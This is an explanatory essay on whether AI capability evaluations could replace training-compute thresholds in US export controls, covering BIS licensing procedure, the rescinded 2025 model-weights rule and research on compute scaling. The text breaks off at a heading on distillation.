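# Whether capability evaluations can replace compute thresholds in AI export controls

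## How an export control decides which items need a license

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission, usually a license, before sending certain goods, software or technical information to another country. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the regulations. Many items the EAR cover can be exported without a license. For machine tools and computer chips, the regulations normally identify the items that do need one by a technical description, such as a precision or a processing speed.

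AI models fit the pattern badly. In January 2025 BIS introduced a license requirement for models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, but it never enforced the requirement and rescinded it in November 2026. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic by letter that two named models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, needed a license, reportedly because of what they could do in cyberattacks. Matthew Eitel of CEPA, a policy research institute, had asked in 2024 whether Washington would control models by the computing power behind them or by their capabilities. Capability has the advantage of being what officials are worried about, but a trigger also has to meet the licensing system's demanding requirements.

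### One item through the system

Under BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an exporter's obligations depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does, such as financing a weapons program.

The exporter first determines whether the EAR apply to the item. The EAR mostly exclude software and technology that are already publicly available, apart from a few categories such as certain encryption software. This exclusion is important for AI models that the developer offers for public download.

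The exporter next classifies its product using the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of item descriptions, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). It can decide for itself which description the product meets or ask BIS for a ruling, which BIS must then give. If the exporter classifies the product wrongly, any license requirement still applies. Items subject to the EAR that meet no description on the list fall into a residual class, EAR99, which includes many ordinary consumer goods and often requires no license.

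The exporter next checks the destination. Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism, and the exporter usually looks these up against the destination in a table called the Commerce Country Chart. An X means that the exporter needs a license unless an exception applies. In a hypothetical example from BIS, an item worth $10,000 is bound for Chad and controlled for national security and anti-terrorism. Chad has an X in the relevant national security column but not in the anti-terrorism column, and one X is enough. The exporter then looks for a license exception, which is a standing permission for exports that meet set conditions. The entry allows one for low-value shipments, but only up to $5,000. It also allows a second, GBS, so the exporter must check the conditions for GBS before concluding that it has to apply for a license.

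An item may still need a license even when the chart doesn't require one. The EAR also restrict exports to certain people and for certain purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction, and these restrictions cover EAR99 items too. License exceptions mostly don't override them. Whether the restrictions apply often depends on what the exporter knows. BIS tells exporters to look for "red flags", such as a customer who declines installation included in the price, or an order for 120-volt equipment in a country that runs on 220 volts. If there are no red flags, the exporter may generally rely on what the customer says.

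Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) reproduces BIS's one-page flow chart for deciding whether an export needs a license. The chart has four outcomes: the EAR do not apply, no license is required, the exporter can use a license exception, or the exporter must apply for a license. In the first three cases, the exporter ships on its own judgment, and no licensing officer has to review the item first.

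### The trigger and the licensing policy

The trigger is the property that makes an item require a license. The licensing policy is the standard BIS uses to decide whether to grant that license. People often confuse the two, and chips are an example of why the difference matters.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which introduced the control on models, also restates the list entry for the most advanced AI chips, 3A090.a. The entry is based on "total processing performance" (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. It covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. These thresholds are a trigger, and a manufacturer can work out from its own specifications whether a product meets them.

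Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that applicants should expect to be refused. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for exports from the United States of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including Nvidia's H200. An H200 bound for China still needed a license after the change, but the application had a better chance of approval. The 21,000 figure is also a threshold, but it affects how BIS reviews an application that the exporter has to file anyway.

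In November 2026, BIS expanded its license requirements for advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a new rule that requires a license to send certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of how the buyer plans to use them. The rule exempts recipients that have a US headquarters or parent if the supplier files monthly reports.

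BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which lists the items or activities that need a license. Ignoring the letter carries the same penalties as any other export control violation (BIS, 2024). Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), which describes the breadth of the June 2026 letter as unprecedented.

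### What there is to control in an AI model

A model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input. Its developers first design the structure of those operations, which produces nonsense until the model is trained. Training feeds the program large amounts of data and adjusts its numerical parameters, called the model weights, until the outputs improve. BIS aimed its 2025 control at the weights because they are what the expensive training run produces, while the structure and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A thief can also copy weights and send them anywhere at once, which is impossible with chips. A model is called open-weight if its developer publishes the weights and closed-weight if the developer keeps them private.

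Most customers of a closed-weight model never receive its weights. They use the model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their requests to the developer's servers and returns the answers. As a result, the weights stay in the United States while the capabilities are sold worldwide, a mismatch Reddie (2026) describes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

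Whether API access is an export is an open legal question. The definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers sending an item out of the country and "deemed exports", which are releases of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A chatbot's answer to a customer in Toronto is not clearly either. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which the industry has relied. Under those opinions, remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. BIS kept that position in 2025 and put no new restrictions on APIs. Under the June 2026 letter, however, access to a model needs a license. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export would then be the weights,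 the act of running the model, or the capability itself. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS authority over remote access, but WilmerHale reported that it had not become law as of mid-November 2026.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a compute threshold is the amount that triggers a control. The 2025 rule set its threshold at 10^26 operations. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips running at full speed would take just under four months. Developers have to plan and budget for a run that large, so they know roughly how much compute it will use before it starts. Training compute is only an indirect measure of what the resulting model can do.

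A capability evaluation measures what a trained model can do. For example, testers might put a model in a simulated company network and count how often it takes over a given machine. The score depends on the model, but also on which tools the testers supply, how they word the instructions, how many attempts they allow, and whether they train the model further for the task. The effort to bring out a model's full ability is usually called elicitation, and doing it poorly can make a strong model look weak. A capability threshold, a trigger set at a level of performance, therefore has to specify the test and its conditions as well as the pass mark.

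A model's training compute is the same whether a foreign customer downloads the weights or sends questions to a server in Virginia, but the capability the customer gets is different. The API customer gets the model with the developer's safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, filters on the answers and monitoring of accounts. Someone who holds the weights can drop the filters and the monitoring, and can try to train the refusals away. A regulator who controls exports by capability has to decide which version to test, because it may well be that only one of them is capable enough to need a license.

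### Two meanings of "replace", and four tests

Because the trigger and the licensing policy are separate, capability evaluations could replace compute thresholds in either one. As the trigger, the control list would specify a level of performance instead of 10^26 operations, and a developer would need a license if its model reached that level. Alternatively, evaluations could become the basis for the licensing decision. Compute or some other simple property would still determine who has to apply, and BIS would use test results to decide whether to grant the license.

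There is some precedent for the more modest option of using capability evaluations to review license applications rather than to decide which items need a license. In 2025, when compute was the trigger for models, BIS planned to review applications partly on "the quantity of compute power or performance of the AI model". Under the 2026 chip policy, favorable review requires a laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial stake in any party to the deal, to confirm the chips' specifications before they ship. The laboratory may test a sample from the batch. Processing performance is a well-defined quantity for chips, but tests of what an AI model can do may not be as repeatable.

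A trigger faces four tests of its own, and they follow from how the system works.

- **Does it track the danger?** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, calls for controls that focus on technologies capable of posing a serious national security threat. A trigger that catches harmless models and lets dangerous ones through fails on the law's own terms, however tidy it is.
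- **Can an exporter apply it in advance?** The exporter classifies its own product and answers for mistakes, so it has to be able to tell which side of the line it is on before it ships. The same statute asks for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely".
- **Does it resist gaming?** A company that would rather not apply has a reason to make its product come out just under the line, whether by changing the product or by changing the measurement.
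- **Can the government check it?** Most exporters never file an application. If one of them wrongly concludes that it needs no license, BIS has to be able to find that out from evidence it can actually get.

These tests matter to different degrees for the two kinds of replacement. Advance knowledge is critical for a trigger, because an exporter who can't tell whether a product needs a license will either break the rule unknowingly or hold back products it was free to sell. It matters less for a licensing decision, because the developer already knows it has to apply and BIS can ask for more testing before it answers. But a licensing decision covers only the models that a trigger has already covered. If a small, cheaply trained model is dangerous but falls below the compute threshold, its developer has no reason to apply, so a capability evaluation at the licensing stage won't catch it, however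 good the evaluation is.

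## The 2025 rule on model weights and its removal

BIS has written one general control on AI models, Commerce Control List entry 4E091. It was a small part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule, which mostly covered chips. BIS published the rule on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to GAO, Congress's audit agency, the rule took effect on January 13 but gave exporters until May 15 to comply. BIS never enforced the rule, so no developer had to apply for a license under 4E091.

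Entry 4E091 is still useful as a detailed example of a compute threshold, because BIS had to settle questions that the phrase "10^26 operations" leaves open, such as whether fine-tuning counts and what happens when someone publishes an equally good model for free. BIS answered the second question with a capability comparison, so 4E091 never relied on compute alone.

### Why BIS chose compute

BIS wanted to control the most capable models, and it treated training compute as "a reasonable proxy" for capability. It relied on research linking a model's performance to its number of parameters, the size of its training dataset and the compute used. Researchers disagreed about whether parameters or data mattered more, but BIS found a general consensus that, for a fixed architecture, more compute goes with better performance. The strength of that relationship is a complicated question. BIS also cited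 the compute budgets that developers set in advance. It wrote that "better measures of model capabilities may become available over time" and that it would consider them.

BIS gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 training operations. First, models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would achieve little. Second, technical experts across the government agreed that the next generation of models, which BIS associated with 10^26 operations, would make it much easier to do things that threaten national security. BIS cited no test results for the second claim.

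The first reason partly addresses the problem that a small, cheap model could be dangerous and still fall under a compute threshold. If comparable models are available abroad, a US license requirement won't keep the capability away from anyone. But this applies only to general-purpose models of ordinary ability for their size. A small closed model that was unusually good at designing pathogens, for example, might have no foreign equivalent, and 4E091 still wouldn't have restricted its export.

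In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It gave no count of closed-weight models above that threshold, but it described models of that size as the next generation, which suggests it thought there were few or none. BIS expected the entire rule, including its chip controls, to add about 800 filings.

### What counted as an operation

The entry covers the "parameters", in practice the weights, of a model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". These are the mathematical operations used in pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, and in any later training such as fine-tuning. The count excludes collecting and cleaning the data, and the computation a finished model uses to answer its users.

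BIS included a formula for the simplest case, a single layer in which every input connects to every output. If the layer has N parameters, the computer processes one piece of training data by multiplying by each parameter and adding up the results, which takes 2N operations. It then works backward through the layer to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which takes another 4N. The total is 6N for each piece of data, or 6ND for a dataset of size D.

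For a language model, the pieces of data are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so the sensible value of N is the number of active parameters. Take a hypothetical model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens of training data:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

This is 40% below the threshold, so the developer could send the weights abroad without a license under 4E091. The developer might then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. If this takes 5 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the weights need a license, even if the model has the same name and number of parameters as before. A developer that keeps improving a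 model therefore has to keep a running total of the operations used to train it.

Counting training operations is harder when a model learns from another model's output. A developer can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one by training the small one on text the large one generates. If only the small model's own training counted, developers could use this method to stay below the compute threshold. When more than 10% of a model's training operations involve unpublished data from a single generating model, BIS therefore requires the developer to add the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must add the operations used to train that model.

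Suppose a developer trains a small model with 3 × 10^25 operations, 20% of them on unpublished text written by a larger closed-weight model. The larger model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and 10^24 to write the text. Under the rule, the small model's count is 3 × 10^25 + 9 × 10^25 + 10^24, or 1.21 × 10^26, so its weights need a license even though neither model reached 10^26 on its own. If the larger model's weights were public, the count would be 3.1 × 10^25. If the generated text accounted for 9% of the training instead of 20%, the count would be 3 × 10^25.

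Further rules limited how much the developer had to add. If several closed-weight models supplied the data, the developer added only the training operations of the model that had used the most. The developer never had to count the same training operation twice. Different checkpoints or fine-tuned versions of one model counted as a single generating model.

These rules probably also affect the reinforcement learning in the first example, because the model's attempts at its tasks are unpublished data generated by a single model. If the 5 × 10^25 operations covered only the adjustments to the weights, the developer would apparently have to add the operations used to produce the attempts. BIS didn't discuss this case, which has become more important as developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning.

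The number in 4E091 depends partly on how much computation was done and partly on legal rules about what counts. A developer can usually work it out from its own records, but may have trouble if it bought training data from another company that won't disclose how much compute its model used.

### Published models and a line that could rise

The entry does not cover published weights, however much compute was used to train them. This follows from the general exclusion for published technology, but BIS also gave policy reasons for it. Open weights let small research groups study safety and small companies build products such as translation applications. BIS judged that these benefits outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best open-weight models were less capable than the best closed-weight ones.

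Once a model is public, there is little point in restricting closed-weight models that are worse than it, because anyone with bad intentions can download the public one. BIS therefore excluded those models as well. In its introduction to the rule, it described them as closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The legal text of the entry uses a more roundabout test:

1. Find the most advanced published model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
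2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model using the most efficient published methods. Call this number X.
3. Exclude any model trained with fewer than X operations.

The effective threshold was therefore 10^26 or X, whichever was higher. In January 2025, no open-weight model was known to be above 10^26, so X made no difference. If someone later published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold would rise to that number, and the hypothetical model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would no longer need a license.

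BIS added that X should not fall as training methods improve, "to provide certainty for this exclusion". A model that was free to export would then remain so even if someone published a more efficient algorithm. However, the exclusion can also release models it wasn't meant to release. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can use 2.5 × 10^26 operations to build a model considerably better than the best open-weight model and still be under an X of 3 × 10^26. BIS was aware of the underlying issue, noting in the same document that closed-weight developers had private algorithmic advances that gave them more capability from the same compute.

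X is also hard to calculate. The entry doesn't name the benchmarks or say how to combine them, and converting a benchmark score into a number of operations requires an estimate of how efficiently the best published methods would reach that score. A developer could classify its own model under the exclusion only by relying on guidance from BIS or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Without either, it had to ask BIS for a ruling.

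The rule used capability benchmarks in its export control trigger, but only to release models from the control. Mistakes would have had limited consequences for a developer, since at worst the threshold of 10^26 operations would have continued to apply.

By 2026, the exclusion might well have mattered. CAISI, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, was comparing open-weight Chinese models with American ones. In July 2026 it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be comparable overall to a US model released about six months earlier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. 4E091 didn't require the best published model to be American, so if the entry had been in force, a Chinese company could have loosened the US control by releasing a strong enough model. BIS intended this, because the control was supposed to stop where foreign availability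 made it useless. But a finding that one model is six months behind another doesn't give a value for X, so the government would still have had to do the conversion.

BIS made a separate allowance for closed-weight models built on open-weight ones. Without it, a company that lightly fine-tuned a very large public model and kept the result private could have needed a license, because the original developer's training would count toward the total. The entry leaves such a model uncontrolled if the additional training is no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of X, whichever is higher. If X were 3 × 10^26, the company could add up to 7.5 × 10^25 operations. BIS's introduction gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, which looks like a drafting error, since the entry's figure is exactly a quarter of 10^26.

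### Who needed a license, and for what

The license requirement for models above the threshold applied to every destination. The licensing policy and the exceptions depended on where the recipient was headquartered.

BIS listed eighteen foreign destinations that it considered low-risk, among them the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. A new license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, allowed companies headquartered in these places or in the United States to export weights. The companies could hold the weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The rule gave them until January 2026 to meet certain BIS security guidelines at the facilities where they stored the weights. The license requirement also didn't apply to releases to regular permanent employees of companies based in the listed destinations or the United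 States, so an American laboratory didn't need a license for each foreign researcher who worked with its weights.

Companies headquartered anywhere else, including India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates as well as China, faced a presumption of denial. BIS justified the policy by citing the damage a single leak could do. A terrorist organization that obtained the weights could have permanent access to all the model's capabilities, and it would be difficult to stop further copies from spreading.

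The control also applied to models trained outside the United States. BIS used a foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain foreign-made items because American technology was used to make them. If a developer in Brazil trained a model above the compute threshold on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights were subject to the EAR too, and sending them to a company in India would require an American license. BIS reasoned that a training run of 10^26 operations isn't possible without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology. Further training on uncontrolled chips would not remove the control. The rule did not cover a model trained from the start on chips that were not subject to the EAR.

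BIS was also concerned about foreign companies training models on rented computers in the United States. It warned cloud providers that it was a red flag if a customer wanted to train a model above the compute threshold and had a parent company outside the low-risk destinations. The provider should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If the customer exported them without a license, BIS could hold the provider responsible for aiding a violation.

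BIS deliberately left API access unrestricted because it wanted to control where the weights were physically located while letting people around the world use the models. The rule also excluded published weights. Somewhat oddly, then, the developer of a controlled model could sell access to customers in most of the world, or publish the weights for everyone to download, but would probably not get permission to put a copy in an Indian company's data center.

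### Eighteen months without enforcement

BIS issued the diffusion rule without first seeking public comment, as the export control statute allows. It invited comments until May 15, 2025, the day exporters had to start complying. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler instructed BIS officials not to enforce it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports.

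According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), several prominent US technology firms had complained that the rule impeded American businesses without addressing the security concerns, while other AI companies had publicly supported it. This dispute was about the burden of the restrictions, so it doesn't tell us much about whether 10^26 was a good threshold for weights or whether compute was the right thing to measure.

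None of the government's stated reasons for abandoning the rule was that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) lists the reasons as excessive regulatory burdens, diplomatic tension with countries the rule had placed in a second tier, and harm to American innovation. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, quotes the department's complaint about relations with "dozens of countries". The second tier was mainly a feature of the chip controls, which capped how much computing power most countries could import, though the weights entry divided countries in a similar way.

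Because the control never operated, BIS didn't process any applications under it or have to decide a disputed count. 4E091 therefore can't be cited as evidence that compute thresholds succeed or fail in practice.

In May 2025, BIS issued guidance on AI training that was based on the purpose of the training rather than the size of the model, and it set no threshold for the number of operations. Mondaq's account of the rescission describes a policy statement about data centers that train models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Supplying advanced chips for this work is a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS could add a foreign company that does the training to the Entity List, its list of parties subject to special license requirements.

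A press release can't repeal a regulation, so the diffusion rule remained in the regulations. Companies had to make what the law firm Pillsbury called "risk-based decisions for compliance". In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release was itself a rule, which the agency would have been legally required to submit to Congress.

The arrangement also created uncertainty about the chip controls. Since 2023, BIS had required a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, or with a parent there, even when they operated in other countries. The diffusion rule had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement was still in force (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS confirmed that it was in guidance issued on May 31, 2026, more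 than a year after the announcement (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

Replacing the rule was also slow. In late February 2026, the Commerce Department circulated a draft within the government that would have based the conditions for chip exports on the size of the planned computing cluster. It withdrew the draft in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would have had a faster approval process, while clusters of 200,000 or more would have required negotiations between governments. The draft limited hardware and set no threshold for the models that customers might train on it.

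### The November 2026 rule

BIS released the replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on November 16, 2026. It formally rescinds the regulations that implemented the diffusion rule and states that the earlier rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the new rule took effect immediately, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, scheduled for November 19.

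The new rule addresses Chinese companies' ability to rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. They used data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and received only the results of the computation. Under the rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that will give companies based in China, or in another arms-embargoed country, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", which is the TPP of all the chips added together. The threshold can apply to one data center or to several that share their workloads (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Access through an intermediary also counts, because a restriction on direct rentals alone would have been easy to get around.

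A data center that already has the chips may also need authorization if it later starts serving such customers. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a license. To show that it did not know of a restricted use, an exporter is supposed to keep records of how the data center checks its customers' ownership. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

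The 12 million TPP figure is a rate of computation, while the old threshold of 10^26 operations was a total. The Vanguard USA, relaying a TechCrunch estimate, puts 12 million TPP at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. If each performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, they would need a little over four years at full speed to reach 10^26. The chip control therefore applies to customers with far less computing power than a developer would want for a training run of that size. It can make large models harder to train, but it does not restrict where the weights of an existing model may go.

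The rule may also be legally vulnerable. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity, like the remote use of software, fell outside the EAR. WilmerHale says the new rule appears to expand BIS's authority, and notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. BIS now says its 2023 chip rule already prohibited these arrangements. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) treats that claim with some amusement. The new rule concerns remote access to chips and doesn't establish that selling access to a model through an API is an export.

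The rescission covers all the regulations behind the diffusion rule, so it should remove 4E091. None of the measures that the law firms describe replaces 4E091 with another entry for model weights. The chip entries and the older restrictions on military and weapons-related uses remain.

The exceptions are two Anthropic models, which Commerce controlled by letter in June 2026 without publishing the requirement in the Federal Register. No published threshold, in operations or any other measure, currently determines whether any other model's weights need a license.

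## How closely training compute tracks what a model can do

BIS never enforced 4E091, so evidence on whether compute works as a trigger has to come from research on AI models. Models trained with more compute still generally perform better, but developers keep changing how they build and use models, and most of these changes allow a more capable model to stay below the same threshold.

### Why compute looked like a good measure

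Developers track a model's error during training as its "loss", which for a language model reflects how poorly it predicts the next token. Loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, and the points lie close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Researchers call this relationship a scaling law.

Export controls are meant to prevent harm, which is only indirectly related to a model's loss. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

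A model's capabilities can improve abruptly even when its loss falls smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero at arithmetic, and then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, since a test that gives no credit for nearly right answers can make steady improvement look sudden. Either way, a regulator can't tell from a smooth loss curve when a model will become able to break into a network.

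Compute also has practical advantages. According to Heim and Koessler, a developer can estimate it before training, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in rented chips, so a threshold at that level mostly spares small companies and universities. And a developer that cut its compute to avoid the rules would get a worse model, unless its training method also improved.

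### How much compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After controlling for release date and developer, they found that ten times more compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

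Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in performance. Nearly half the variation was specific to the individual model, even after the researchers accounted for compute, date and developer. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th, and 186 times as much on a mathematics test. With a 41-fold gap, an efficient model trained with 10^25 operations could match an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10^26, but a threshold of 10^26 would cover only the inefficient one.

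Compute mattered much more for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top scorer in their first period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the top scorer in their last. These percentages come from breaking down the scores of only two models, so they are weaker evidence than the figure for the whole sample. They also depend on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 operations to train, which may be too high. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the growth of earlier GPT models. However, when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, compute was still the main driver of progress among the top models.

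A compute threshold should therefore work reasonably well if it is close to the training compute of the most advanced models of its day, and badly if it is close to that of ordinary models. The BIS threshold started out close to the most advanced models, but the number was fixed, so how well it worked would have depended on how long it stayed there.

### The falling cost of a given capability

Researchers call improvements that let a developer reach the same performance with less training compute "algorithmic progress". The name is slightly misleading, because much of the gain may come from better data. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could score a modest 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing. The compute required fell 50-fold over their study period, or nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers.

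Estimates vary widely on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues found that it fell about threefold each year, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The 2024 paper used data from 2012 to 2023 and focused on pre-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many tests on a common scale to compare models that had not taken any of the same tests. It estimated that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range from 1 (no reduction) to 50.

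MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. It drew a line through the models that reached each level with the least compute, and included gains from post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. In the comments on MIRI's post, one reader called the estimate too high, and the discussion also raised the lack of good compute figures for closed models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some of the published estimates by close to a factor of ten.

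These rates make a large difference to a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / r^t operations after t years. The table applies this formula to two years, with costs based on Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for 10^26 operations.

| Yearly gain | Operations needed after two years | Cost of the chips |
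|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | $7.8 million |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.9 million |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^23 | $270,000 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | $19,000 |

4E091 stayed in the regulations for 22 months. Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could by the end of that period have trained a model with the capability BIS had in mind using little more than a tenth of the threshold compute, and the control would not have covered it.

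The bottom rows deserve some skepticism. The calculation assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for every capability and at every scale, but the largest measured gains are for undemanding tests. Some advances also help only in large training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* attributes a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Part of the progress is proprietary, so a developer without the best methods needs more compute than estimated here.

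A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, because developers keep building larger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will have passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 will have passed 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Many of the 81 may be unremarkable by then. A regulator could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but it would then have to deal with even more models, many of them from smaller companies. Raising the threshold to reduce that workload would exempt more capable models.

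### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

Until about September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers then found ways to improve models much more through post-training, mainly by using reinforcement learning to teach them to reason through problems before answering. Tripling the small amount of post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling the large amount of pre-training compute.

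Epoch illustrates the effect with GPT-4.5, using rough figures of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. With the new techniques, a developer could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving is an approximation based on limited data, and it varies from test to test.

Epoch thinks this is how OpenAI was able to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and get better results on many tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI hasn't confirmed how much compute it used for either model. If Epoch is right, a threshold set between the two amounts would have required a license for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-5. OpenAI had apparently already been disappointed by what it gained from a larger model. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed the company considered GPT-4.5 worse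 at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 even with post-training included, so counting the reinforcement learning, as 4E091 did, doesn't solve the problem. The count also leaves out the experiments needed to develop better training methods. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5.

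The drop in training compute may have been temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, and Epoch AI pointed out that post-training would soon make up a large share of total training compute. After that, further growth would require larger training runs again. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

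That forecast is hard to check because there are no public compute estimates for the closed-weight models of 2026. For the same reason, outsiders can't tell whether the 2025 threshold would have covered Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Computation at the time of use

A user can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could make a model below a compute threshold as powerful as one above it.

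Performance eventually levels off as a model is given more computation, and researchers need time to find ways past each plateau. Ord doubts that anyone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation could make good use of most of it.

A regulator could try to add the compute used to run a model to the threshold, but the total would depend on how each customer used the model. This is especially awkward for an export control on weights, because the exporter knows how much compute went into training, but the foreign recipient decides how much to use when running the model and can change that amount after the weights arrive. A user can also supply new information with a question, such as a set of specialist biology papers, without adding to the training count.

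### Distillation

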